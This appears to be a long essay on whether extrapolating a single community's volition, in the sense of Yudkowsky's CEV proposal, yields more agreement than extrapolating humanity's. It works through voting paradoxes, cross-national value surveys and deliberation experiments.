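Suppose humanity consists of two equally large communities. In one, 90% of people would favour a plan, and in the other, 10% would. The larger side makes up 90% of each community, but humanity as a whole is evenly split. Two members of the same community agree 82% of the time, while two people from different communities agree 18% of the time. These numbers make the case for a community base look very strong.

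But extrapolating each community separately doesn't settle matters that affect both, such as the river that one community wants to dam. Suppose one community wants to cool the Earth by dimming sunlight and the other opposes it. Two AIs that each extrapolated one community would receive clear but opposite instructions. An AI that extrapolated everyone would find an even split and have good reason not to dim the sunlight.

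Now suppose there are ten equally large communities. In nine of them 84% favour a plan, and in the tenth 44% do.

| | In favour | Larger side | Chance that two members agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 84% | 84% | 73% |
| The tenth | 44% | 56% | 51% |
| Humanity | 80% | 80% | 68% |

The nine communities agree slightly more than humanity does, but the tenth is nearly evenly split. If programmers in the tenth community extrapolated only their own people's volitions, they would find a 56% majority against the plan instead of humanity's 80% majority for it.

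The larger side makes up 81.2% of a community on average across the ten communities. If this average weights communities by population, it can never fall below humanity's figure. It equals that figure if every community's majority is on the same side, and it is higher if some communities lean the other way. The chance that two members agree behaves similarly, averaging 71% within communities compared with 68% for humanity. The fact that communities agree more on average therefore means little, but the size of the difference matters, and so does whether a particular community agrees more than humanity.

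Both examples take the boundaries between communities as given. Conway and Schaller describe a method that doesn't need them. A researcher counts how often people agree with their immediate neighbours, then compares that count with the one expected if the same opinions were scattered at random. This can reveal pockets of agreement in a population that looks deeply divided as a whole, although it doesn't explain why the neighbours agree.

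### How strongly, how often and how predictably

A group can agree strongly on a few questions or moderately on many. For example, out of ten questions, one community might have majorities of 95% on three and 55% on seven, while another has majorities of 75% on all ten. With a threshold of 90%, the first community agrees on three questions and the second on none. With a threshold of 70%, the first still agrees on three, but the second agrees on all ten. Yudkowsky's proposal requires less agreement for an AI to prevent something than to bring it about, so the second community might give an AI more to prevent and the first more to bring about.

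The count also depends on who writes the questions. Someone could split one question about keeping hospitals open into seven, one for each day of the week, and a group that supports keeping them open would look more united because the same agreement would be counted seven times.

Two groups with equally little agreement can be divided in different ways. A hundred people might form two camps that rank ten options in opposite orders, or each person might have a different ranking. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) treats polarization and diversity as separate properties and designs measures for them, because existing theory had good measures only for agreement. Separating two communities would produce two groups that each agreed if humanity were polarized between them, but only smaller diverse groups if humanity were diverse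 throughout. Humanity has far more than two communities, and *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026), which studies votes where people mark every option they accept, leaves better measures of polarization among more than two groups to future work.

Predictability is different again. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might predict some volitions of a whole population much more reliably than those of one person. If each person independently has an 80% chance of favouring a wish, a forecast that Greta will favour it is wrong one time in five. But in a group of *n* people, the percentage in favour has a standard deviation, which is the typical size of its departure from 80%, of

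√(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*)

In a group of about 2,700 people, random variation is small enough to give 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% will be in favour, the same range as in Yudkowsky's example. Iceland has far more people than that, so the share in favour there would be almost as predictable as the share across humanity.

The calculation works only if chance events affect people independently. If one speech could sway all of Iceland, the individual uncertainties would not cancel out, and the country could be as hard to predict as a single person. Close contact might therefore increase agreement within a community while making it harder to predict what its members will agree on.

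Yudkowsky adds that an AI might look for a solution that is good enough across the range of things the population might want. He warns that this solution may not match any individual's best decision, or even the best vote of any real population.

### When majorities go round in a circle

With more than two options, a group can have clear majorities and still have no consistent preference. Suppose three Icelanders, Anna, Björn and Katrín, have to decide whether a piece of land should become a school, a harbour or a forest. They know all the facts, and each has a definite ranking.

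| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | School | Harbour | Forest |
| Björn | Harbour | Forest | School |
| Katrín | Forest | School | Harbour |

Anna and Katrín prefer the school to the harbour. Anna and Björn prefer the harbour to the forest. But Björn and Katrín prefer the forest to the school. Whatever the three choose, two of them would rather have something else. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the 18th-century French mathematician who described it.

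If the villagers vote on two options at a time and keep the winner, the result depends on the order of the votes. The forest wins if they first vote between the school and the harbour, but the school wins if they first vote between the harbour and the forest. An AI that took majority votes would be carrying out its programmers' choice of voting order more than the villagers' wishes.

Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains a result that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose a rule turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Suppose also that it ranks one option above another whenever everybody does, and that its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that any such rule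 makes one person a dictator, meaning that the group always shares that person's strict preferences.

The theorem applies to three villagers as much as to all of humanity. But it requires the rule to handle every possible set of rankings, and some sets may never occur. For example, if people are dividing a pie and each cares only about their own slice, the rule needn't handle someone who prefers a smaller slice. Similarly, the theorem might not apply to a community whose members' rankings follow a common pattern.

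### Sharing a way of ordering the options

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found that majority cycles cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes options less the farther they lie from it in either direction. Suppose five Icelanders think the ideal fishing quota is 100, 150, 200, 300 and 400 thousand tonnes respectively, and each prefers quotas closer to their own ideal. No two have the same favourite, but 200 beats every other quota by at least three votes to two. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite always wins or ties.

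Anna, Björn and Katrín's preferences aren't single-peaked, because whichever option is in the middle, one of them ranks it last. Katrín ranks the harbour last, Anna the forest and Björn the school. Now suppose Björn comes to see the question as how much to build, with the forest at one end, the harbour at the other and the school in between. He still likes the harbour best but now prefers the school to the forest. The school then beats both alternatives, although all three still have different favourites.

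In *Two Concepts of Agreement*, List (2002) distinguishes substantive agreement, which is agreement on the answer, from meta-level agreement, which is agreement on a common dimension for thinking about the question. He thinks meta-level agreement is often easier to reach and more useful for avoiding cycles. He cites work by William Gehrlein showing that groups with more similar preferences have fewer cycles, but that the connection is weaker than one might hope. Other studies he cites suggest that a consistent result is likely even if only 75% of people, or fewer, fit a common ordering. A community may therefore benefit more from members who order the options along the same dimension than from members who are similar.

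A shared language and institutions might supply such an order. Icelanders who have heard years of debate about fishing may all see it as a question of how many tonnes to allow, while outsiders might see it as a question of who owns the sea. Political parties can also train people to place many issues on a single left-right line. These are plausible guesses. List reports that discussion can increase single-peakedness, but his argument is not about a common language or history.

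List says that discussion would have to get people to agree on a single dimension and on where each option lies on it, and then get each person to form preferences that fit. Extrapolation should help everyone with much of this. Better knowledge would help Fred and Greta agree on where the options lie, since that is often a factual matter, and better thinking would help them form preferences that fit the dimension. Choosing the dimension is harder because it often depends on values, so if a community has an advantage after extrapolation, it is probably in making that choice.

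Even neighbours may not share a dimension. One may judge a new factory by the jobs it brings and another by its effect on a river, and List accepts that learning all the facts may not resolve this difference. Ottonelli and Porello, in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that agreement of this kind is very demanding once all its conditions are spelled out, and leaves little room for pluralism. If they are right, requiring the members of a community to share one ordering may come close to requiring them to share their values.

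Single-peaked preferences also don't guarantee coherence. The quota of 200 thousand tonnes wins some of its votes by only three to two, and four of the five people would prefer a different number. This is enough for a parliament to decide, but it gives little guidance to an AI that needs strong agreement before it acts.

### Strong feelings and muddled wishes

All these models leave out how much people care. Suppose that in the nine communities where 84% favour the plan, each opponent cares six times as much as each supporter. If each preference is weighted by its strength, the opponents have a total weight of 96 (16 × 6) and the supporters 84. Most people still favour the plan, but an AI that took strength into account might reject it.

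To measure agreement, the AI would need to compare one person's feelings with another's. In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lukeprog (2011) hopes that brain activity provides a natural unit, the number of electrical impulses per second, which would also avoid Arrow's theorem. Commenter Wei Dai objects that economists' usual measure of a person's preferences has no fixed scale. Scoring Fred's two options 0 and 1 predicts the same choices as scoring them 0 and 100, but the second version gives him a hundred times the influence when the AI adds up everyone's scores. Dai thinks it would be morally indefensible to use whichever scale a person's brain happens to use. Another commenter imagines someone modifying their own mind to multiply all their scores by 100, which would leave their choices the same but give them much more influence.

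In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), Yudkowsky asks what would go wrong if an AI added up everyone's scores. A commenter warns of utility monsters, people whose scores are so large that they outweigh everyone else's. To prevent this, Yudkowsky suggests imagining an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend on outcomes. Another option is to give everyone's worst outcome a score of 0 and their best a score of 1, but these scores can change when someone adds an option. If Fred is choosing only between a school and a harbour, the gap between their scores is 1. If the destruction of his islands becomes a third option, the gap might shrink to 0.01, although he cares about the school as much as before.

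A shared upbringing might make feelings easier to compare. Two Icelanders who both say they are furious probably mean something similar, whereas Greta and Fred, without that shared background, may express the same anger very differently. This would make agreement within a community easier to measure, but it would not increase that agreement.

Muddle can also change the balance. In the tenth community, 56% oppose the plan and 44% favour it. Suppose half of the opponents are muddled, and the AI gives their opposition half weight. The opposition then has a total weight of 42, less than the 44 in favour. Yudkowsky doesn't say how large this discount should be, and a small change in it could reverse which way the community appears to lean.

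## How much values differ within and between societies

Surveys can replace the invented percentages in these examples with real ones, though only for what people want now. Most large surveys compare countries, and a country is often a poor match for a community. Taras, Steel and Kirkman point out in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016) that Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. In some former colonies, people have much the same culture as their neighbours across the border but a different one from some of their compatriots. When a country contains several communities, a survey that compares countries counts the differences between those communities as disagreement within the country, which can make communities look less distinctive than they are.

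### The between-society share

Suppose people around the world rate the importance of obedience from 1 to 10. Some of the variance in their ratings comes from differences between national averages, and the rest comes from disagreement among people in the same country. The between-society share is the first part divided by the total variance.

This share determines how much closer compatriots are to each other than people in general are. If the total variance is σ² and the between-society share is *s*, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between two randomly chosen humans is √(2σ²). Two compatriots have the same national average, so only the variance within countries separates them, and their typical gap is √(2σ²(1 − *s*)). Dividing the second gap by the first gives

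√(1 − *s*)

If 10% of the variance in values lies between societies, two compatriots are typically only about 5% closer in their values than two random humans. At 40%, they are about 23% closer. The share would have to reach 75% for compatriots to be half as far apart as two random humans.

The same arithmetic works for a yes-or-no question. Suppose humanity is evenly split, with half the countries leaning towards yes and the other half equally far towards no.

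| Between-society share | Support in the two kinds of country | Chance that two compatriots agree | How much closer compatriots are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% and 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 66% and 34% | 55% | 5% |
| 40% | 82% and 18% | 70% | 23% |

Unlike unanimity, this measure doesn't favour small groups. But it is an average, so it can hide a large difference between one society and the rest. In the earlier example of ten communities, 84% favoured a plan in each of nine communities, and the tenth was nearly evenly split. The between-society share is only 9%, and all of it comes from the difference between the tenth community and the other nine, which are identical.

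Cultural differences can be obvious to any traveller even if only a small share of the variation in values lies between countries. Small differences between countries add up across questions, so someone who knew your answers to two hundred questions could probably guess your country. On any one question, though, your answer wouldn't be much closer to your compatriots' answers than to those of people in other countries.

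### Values that most countries rank alike

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a questionnaire that asks people to rate values such as freedom, wealth or obedience as guiding principles. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) combined answers to it from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries with data from two other surveys. One covered representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and the other, the World Values Survey, covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. The three surveys measured values differently, so a result that appeared in all of them was unlikely to come from the wording of one questionnaire.

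One cross-country study found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity values, such as obedience, fit the pattern we would expect if each nation had its own shared culture. On most of these broad priorities, extrapolating the volition of one country would therefore start from little more agreement than extrapolating that of humanity.

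People who share broad priorities can still disagree about how to act on them. Fred and Greta might both put loyalty first, but he would hire a cousin out of loyalty to his family, while she would refuse out of loyalty to her employer. People in Brazil, India and Britain differ somewhat in the examples they associate with abstract values, but their examples vary more within each country than between countries. So, at least in these three countries, people who agree on abstract values aren't deeply divided along national lines over what those values mean.

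Written descriptions of small societies give a similar picture. The anthropologists Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse published a study in 2019 of ethnographic records from 60 societies, many of them without states or industry. They looked for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour:

- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
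- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting other people's property

Of the 962 judgements of the behaviour, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated by others.

This is good evidence that people in very different societies recognise the same basic virtues. It is much weaker evidence that they agree on hard cases, because most of those involve a conflict between virtues. Fred's people approve of helping relatives and Greta's approve of fairness, and each probably approves of the other virtue too. They disagree about which should take priority when a cousin wants the only job available. Curry and his colleagues expected societies to rank the seven behaviours differently, but they could not determine the rankings by counting approvals. An ethnographer also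 usually records what a society's members generally say, so the records contain little about dissenters.

The Moral Machine, the survey about self-driving cars behind Sołoducha's "clustered volition", forced people to choose between things they value. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. When they grouped 130 countries by average answers, the preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which is mostly Latin American countries and countries with French influence.

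These differences are mostly in how strongly people hold preferences that all three clusters share. However, the clusters are based on national averages, so they don't show how much two Japanese people disagree. The respondents were volunteers who had found the website, and many were young, male and well educated. Respondents from different countries may therefore be more alike than the general populations of those countries.

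### Religion and sexuality

The results differ on some contested subjects. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, calculated the between-society share for 243 questions in the latest wave of the World Values Survey, which covered 87,882 people in 59 countries. They had twenty people sort the questions into subjects. The average shares differ widely between subjects, and the formula above converts them into gaps.

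| Subject | Average between-society share | How much closer compatriots are |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 9% | 5% |
| Economic values | 13% | 7% |
| Migration | 17% | 9% |
| Corruption | 17% | 9% |
| Religion | 26% | 14% |
| Sexuality | 31% | 17% |

Even on sexuality, most of the variation lies within countries, and differences between countries account for no more than half the variation on any question in the survey. If they account for 31% on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, some countries might have 78% in favour and others 22%. Two people from the same country would then agree 66% of the time, compared with 50% for two people chosen at random from all the countries. But more than a fifth of people in each country would still disagree with their country's majority, and many of them would care intensely about the issue.

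The contrast between broad and contested values comes partly from how specific the questions are. Nearly everyone in every country calls family important, so that question has a very low share. Palikot and colleagues suspect that a question about wanting a fulfilling sex life would also get similar answers everywhere, but the survey asks more specific questions, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable. An AI extrapolating volitions could learn from broad questions that people want families to do well, but it would need specific ones to learn which couples people would allow to marry.

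Palikot and colleagues suggest that evolution may explain some of the pattern. Human children die if nobody looks after them, so populations could not differ much about whether family matters, but they could still differ about how a family should be organised. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that complex adaptations are universal, but it also shows that the argument settles little. Palikot and colleagues also suggest that older institutions such as religion have had more time to diverge, and that subjects shaped by more factors vary more. They thought of all three explanations after seeing the results, and they concede that each fails to explain some of the results.

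The exact shares also depend on which countries take part. When Palikot and colleagues added a European survey, bringing the total to 88 countries and 147,260 people, the new shares correlated only moderately with the old ones (*r* = 0.60). A survey dominated by European countries leaves out some of the largest contrasts and gives a lot of weight to smaller ones.

People's wishes about religion and sexuality may or may not depend on a belief about God, as with the imagined zealot's wish to see sinners punished. A person's survey answer on whether divorce is justifiable doesn't show whether it depends on such a belief.

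### How errors in the answers affect the share

Errors can make the measured share of variation in values between societies too large or too small. Translation usually makes it too large. If the word for "obedience" suggests good manners in one language and submission in another, speakers of the first will tend to rate it higher, and the survey results will show a difference in values even if both countries value obedience equally.

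Surveys can understate differences between societies because people may rate themselves against those around them. If Greta is asked how much she values punctuality, she may compare herself with other people in Hamburg and choose the middle of the scale. Someone in a more relaxed city may do the same, and the two will look alike even if Greta cares much more about being on time. People in some countries also tend to choose the ends of a scale whatever the question. Fischer and Schwartz checked for both effects and ruled them out as explanations for the consensus they found.

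Careless and undecided answers also reduce the between-country share of variance, because they add variation within every country. Suppose the variance on a question is 100, with 10 between countries and 90 within them. If 40 of the 90 comes from people who would have answered differently the following week, the between-country share for stable opinions is 10 out of 60, or about 17%. Two compatriots would then be about 9% closer to each other than two random humans, rather than 5%. Some of the changeable answers are mistakes in filling in the form. Others come from people with no settled wish, and an AI carrying out CEV would have to take that into account as part of their volition.

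The World Values Survey's samples are meant to match each country's population on the main characteristics, but they may miss groups such as indigenous peoples. Hunter-gatherers like Fred are probably among the people least likely to answer a questionnaire, so the range of human values may be wider than the surveys show.

### Distances between particular countries

The between-society share covers all countries together, but someone choosing an extrapolation base might want to know how far apart two particular countries are. Comparing national averages can be misleading because they don't show how much people within each country disagree. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on a well-known scale of individualism, but Brazilians disagree among themselves more than Turks do in their beliefs and values overall.

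Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, borrowed a measure from population genetics to deal with this problem. Geneticists use the fixation index to calculate how separate two populations are from the frequencies of their gene variants. Muthukrishna and colleagues treat each survey question as a place in the genome and each possible answer as a variant. For two populations, the index is

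(*H*ₜ − *H*₉) / *H*ₜ

Here *H*ₜ is how often two people drawn from both populations combined give different answers, and *H*₉ is how often two people from the same population do. The index is the between-society share for a pair of countries. It is 0 if each answer is equally common in both populations, and 1 if everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no.

They applied it to answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014, and averaged the result over many questions. The home countries of the foreign business students in *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* range from 0.025 to 0.192 in distance from the United States. If the combined population of two equally large countries were evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.025 would mean that 58% say yes in one country and 42% in the other.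 A distance of 0.192 would mean 72% and 28%.

Regions within one country can also be far apart. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, which compares several such measurements, reports that Muthukrishna and colleagues found distances of up to 0.12 within a country. This corresponds to 67% in one region and 33% in another on the same imaginary question, a larger difference than between the United States and the countries closest to it in values. The United States was relatively homogeneous. A national extrapolation base might therefore work reasonably well as a community base for Americans, but in some other countries it would combine regions that differ as much as separate nations do.

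However, the subjects that varied most between countries also varied most between areas of every other size studied. Palikot and colleagues repeated their analysis for 3,524 towns and other residential areas, 791 regions, and seven large cultural zones, and found correlations above 0.92.

### Whether other groupings do better

Some other way of grouping people may account for more of the variation than countries do. Taras and colleagues tested this with 558 publications that used the four cultural dimensions of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who studied the attitudes of IBM employees. The dimensions are acceptance of unequal power, individualism, competitiveness (which Hofstede called masculinity) and discomfort with uncertainty. Depending on the dimension, 16% to 21% of the variation was between countries.

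Occupation explained some values better than country did. With only seven categories, such as worker, student and top manager, it accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power, and for more of the variation in individualism than country did. Country explained more of the variation in competitiveness, at 18.5% against 12.8% for occupation. Education and generation came fairly close to country on unequal power and uncertainty, but age and gender explained very little. The paper suggests that a Manhattan lawyer's values about work may be closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

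The lawyers are only an illustration, and the percentages have a serious limitation. Taras and colleagues had the average scores of groups of respondents, not each person's answers. Averaging removes the differences between people within each group, which makes every way of sorting the groups seem to explain more of the variation. For example, suppose the variance between countries is 1, the variance between groups in the same country is 4, and the variance between individuals in the same group is 15. Country then accounts for 5% of the variance between individuals (1/20) but 20% of the variance between group averages (1/5). These numbers are invented but close to real ones. Hofstede found that country explained only 4.2% of the variance in individual answers, and a later analysis of his data put the figure between 1% and 7%. Averaging probably also inflates the figure of one half for occupation.

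Another of their results is less impressive than it looks. Economic freedom appeared to account for nearly half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power, far more than country did. But everyone in a country at a given time has the same level of economic freedom, so grouping people by it mostly merges countries, and merging groups can't increase the variation between them. The higher figure must come from changes over time or from limitations in the data, such as the researchers having to treat all Arab countries as one.

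Education predicts an individual's values less well than these group averages suggest. When two groups, such as people with more and less education, are asked about broad human values, their answers are on average more than 90% similar. If two groups of equal size have bell-shaped distributions that overlap by 90%, group membership explains less than 2% of the variance in answers.

In data from 243,118 people in 88 countries, those who shared both a religious tradition and a level of commitment to it had more similar values than those who didn't, whether or not they lived in the same country. This held even when the comparison left out openly religious values. People without a religion also resembled each other across borders. Nationality was still the stronger influence, but a Catholic in Poland and a Catholic in the Philippines may well share some values that neither shares with a non-religious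 neighbour.

A religion can also meet much of the definition of a community. Members of the Catholic Church, for example, share a history and institutions, though not an everyday language. An occupation fits the definition less well. If lawyers everywhere agreed with each other more than Icelanders do, that would support extrapolating the volitions of a group of similar people, such as the living Nobel laureates, but it would count against the idea that a shared language and national institutions produce agreement.

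Combining several groupings would increase agreement further. Icelandic Lutherans born in the 1960s who work as nurses presumably have more in common than Icelanders in general do. But adding groupings eventually leads back to a base of one person, so a narrow base needs some justification other than lower variance.

### How values have changed since 1981

Differences in values between countries have grown over time. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed 40 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in every wave from 1981 to 2022, with 406,185 respondents in 76 countries. The spread of national averages tended to increase over time for 27 of the questions.

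National averages diverged most on tolerance and obedience. Between the first wave and the last, their standard deviation grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia, and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. When the survey first covered Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By the most recent survey, the figure had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan.

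Growth of this size can greatly increase the between-society share of variance. A 141% increase in the standard deviation multiplies the variance between countries by nearly 6. If the variance within countries stays the same, a share of 7% becomes 30%. This is only an illustration, partly because the survey added many countries over the years, and a more varied set of countries would have more varied averages even if nobody's opinion changed. Jackson and Medvedev therefore also followed a fixed set of 33 countries. These countries differed more in the 2000s than in the 1990s, so the divergence appears to be real, but the differences between them didn't change significantly in the following decade.

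Wealth is the best predictor of which countries have similar values. Compatriots may therefore agree partly because they have similar standards of living, which they also share with people in equally rich countries. But growing richer does not have the same effect everywhere. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from roughly $25,000 to $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. Something other than wealth must have influenced how people responded, and the two places' different histories are an obvious candidate.

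Nearby countries, meanwhile, have become more alike. The association between geographical closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last, on a scale where 0 means no association. Singapore and South Korea, for example, have values more similar to each other's than to those of equally rich Western countries. If the trend continued, the most natural communities for an AI to extrapolate might be regions larger than any nation.

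This history is some evidence against the expectation that humanity will agree once it has "grown up farther together". Trade, travel and communication between countries increased greatly in the four decades after 1981, and Jackson and Medvedev conclude that such contact is not enough to make values converge. However, watching another country's films and buying its phones is very different from growing up with its people. Most Australians and Pakistanis have never had to agree with each other on anything, and neither group spent those years under the improved conditions that CEV describes.

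Disagreement among compatriots rose in some countries and fell in others, with no overall trend. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries whose citizens agree more tend to have values further from those of the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians, for instance, largely agree that divorce and abortion can be justified, and a different consensus has formed in China and in Ghana. Indians and South Africans disagree more among themselves, and their national averages are closer to the world's.

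The association is weak, and some of it arises because the scale has limits. If nearly everyone in a country chooses the lowest possible score, its people must agree and its average must be extreme, whereas people in a country with an average in the middle may agree or disagree to any degree. But an AI that extrapolated a single community would meet the same pattern for the same reason, so the communities that gave it the clearest instructions would often be those whose wishes the rest of humanity was least likely to share.

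## Whether reflection and discussion reduce disagreement

Surveys record opinions that people may never have had to explain. Researchers can give people information and a few hours of discussion, and compare their opinions before and after, though they can't give them decades more to mature. Whether people's opinions converge depends a good deal on whom they talk to.

### Two cities in Colorado

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples only with people from their own city. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group also came to agree more with each other, and Schkade and colleagues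 report that the division between the two cities grew significantly.

In a hypothetical example, equal numbers of people from two cities rate a climate treaty from 1 to 10. Discussion narrows the differences within each city but moves the two cities' average ratings apart.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average in each city | 4 and 7 | 3 and 8 |
| Standard deviation within each city | 2 | 1.5 |
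| Typical gap between two people from the same city | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Typical gap between two people chosen from both cities | 3.5 | 4.1 |

After the discussion, the share of variance between the cities rises from 36% to 74%, and the participants as a whole disagree more than they did at the start. Part of the new agreement within each city exists only because the two cities talked separately. Even so, the measures used for countries would make the case for a community base look twice as good as before.

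This is the pattern to worry about if an AI extrapolates communities separately. As with the plan to dim sunlight, the AI could get clear but opposite instructions, and the separate extrapolations might themselves have widened the disagreement. Each side would also be more certain of its position and have fewer members who sympathised with the other.

The Colorado study is small, and the researchers set out to study like-minded people. A real community base for Boulder would include its conservatives. The two cities also share a language, a state government and most of their history, so they could easily count as one community by the definition used here. The experiment is better evidence about discussion among people who share an opinion than about discussion within a community.

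### Like-minded and mixed groups in Finland

Researchers have several explanations for why like-minded groups become more extreme. Members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. They may also move towards the majority to feel that they belong, and anyone with doubts may keep quiet for fear of being left out. *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013) tested whether balanced information and fair discussion rules would prevent this.

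Researchers sent a 14-question survey about immigration to 12,000 adults around the Finnish city of Turku and scored each respondent from 0 (most opposed) to 14 (most in favour). They excluded people near the middle and invited some of the rest to a day of discussion, which 207 attended. They randomly assigned each participant to either a like-minded group or a mixed group with four supporters and four opponents. All participants heard the same factual briefing, then spent about three hours in groups of roughly eight, with a trained moderator and written rules about respect and giving reasons. A control group of 369 people only filled in questionnaires.

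The difference between the average supporter and the average opponent changed as follows.

| | Gap before | Gap after | Gap three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 5.39 | 5.00 | 4.45 |
| Mixed groups | 5.62 | 3.78 | 3.72 |
| Control group | 5.85 | 4.84 | |

The two sides did not move apart as they had in Colorado, even when people talked only with others on their own side. Opponents in like-minded groups became more favourable to immigration, moving from an average of 5.05 to 5.73, and then to 6.15 three weeks later. Rules and information therefore seem to affect whether discussion drives the sides apart.

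Like-minded discussion looks less harmless when compared with the control group, though. The gap between the two sides shrank by about 1.0 in the control group, which had no discussion, and by 0.4 in the like-minded groups. Grönlund and colleagues suggest that answering the questionnaires made people think. Another likely cause is that the researchers had selected people with strong scores, some of whom had answered more strongly than usual the first time and would have scored nearer the middle on any second attempt. Whatever the cause, it should have affected every group, so the control group shows roughly what would have happened without discussion. Relative to the control group, like-minded discussion left the two sides about 0.6 further apart, and mixed discussion brought them about 0.8 closer. Most of the 0.6 came from supporters, who drifted towards the middle in the control group but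 moved slightly away from it in like-minded groups.

In mixed groups, almost all the movement came from opponents, whose scores rose from 4.33 to 6.12 while supporters' scores barely changed. On the day, 27 of the 86 opponents crossed to the other side of the scale, and none of the 121 supporters did. The result may have been exaggerated because the most determined opponents tended not to turn up, and because the lottery happened to put stronger opponents, who had further to move, in the mixed groups.

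All these people lived around one city, so the experiment varied whether group members agreed at the start but not which community they came from. Its mixed groups are therefore a fair model of a community base, which would include both sides. Their results suggest that a community can become less divided if its opposing camps talk to each other, but the experiment did not test whether the same is true of people from different communities, such as a Finn and a Nigerian.

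People who move to an extreme haven't necessarily reasoned badly. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, compared participants who had become more extreme with those who had become more moderate in a Finnish experiment on immigration. They found no difference in social background or in cognitive or emotional profiles. An AI therefore could not assume that a volition had gone wrong because it ended up far from everyone else's.

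### What a weekend of discussion does to a random sample

The Finnish organisers chose people with clear opinions. A deliberative poll instead starts with a random sample of a population, including people who have hardly thought about the subject. Its organisers send participants balanced briefing material, then bring them together, usually for a weekend. Participants talk in randomly assigned small groups and question panels of experts who disagree. They fill in the same confidential questionnaire at the start and the end, and nobody asks them to reach a decision together.

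Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, combined 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They asked whether discussion merely makes group members alike or moves them towards what they call full-consideration attitudes, the opinions people would hold with unlimited information and reflection. A full-consideration attitude is close to an extrapolated volition, but narrower, because it concerns opinions about policy and takes the person's own values and interests as the standard. Like Yudkowsky, Luskin and colleagues say that nobody can observe it.

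On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of opinion within a group fell by an average of 0.013. In a group of 20, it would fall by more than that, 0.015, if two people at opposite ends each moved 0.1 towards the middle and nobody else moved. Agreement rose in 59.5% of the 2,601 combinations of group and issue, not much more than the half expected by chance. Group averages moved slightly towards the midpoint of the scale.

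The average participant's opinion moved by 0.203, about a fifth of the scale, so many participants changed their minds without ending up closer together. Luskin and colleagues explain this by two kinds of influence outside the discussion. Some, such as partisan news and living among people like oneself, push opinions apart. Others, mainly ignorance and lack of interest, keep opinions near the middle. Good discussion weakens both kinds, so it may reduce disagreement on one issue and increase it on another.

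Discussion can give each person a more definite opinion that they can defend, yet leave the group more divided. For example, when first asked about a plan to dam a river most of them have never heard of, nearly everyone in a country might answer "neither for nor against". After a discussion, those who care most about cheap electricity might support the dam, and those who care most about salmon might oppose it. Extrapolation could do the same on a larger scale, reducing the spread and muddle in each volition but also the coherence among them.

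Seventeen of the 21 polls took place in Britain, the United States or Australia, and most drew their participants from one country or region. Each small group was therefore a random sample of something like a community. If a shared background made people converge as they learned more, a weekend spent learning with people from the same country should have produced more agreement than the polls recorded.

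James Fishkin, who helped develop the method, is more hopeful. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, analyses America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend to discuss five major issues and compared them with a control group. In *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical* (2025), Fishkin argues from similar events that deliberation can reduce polarization.

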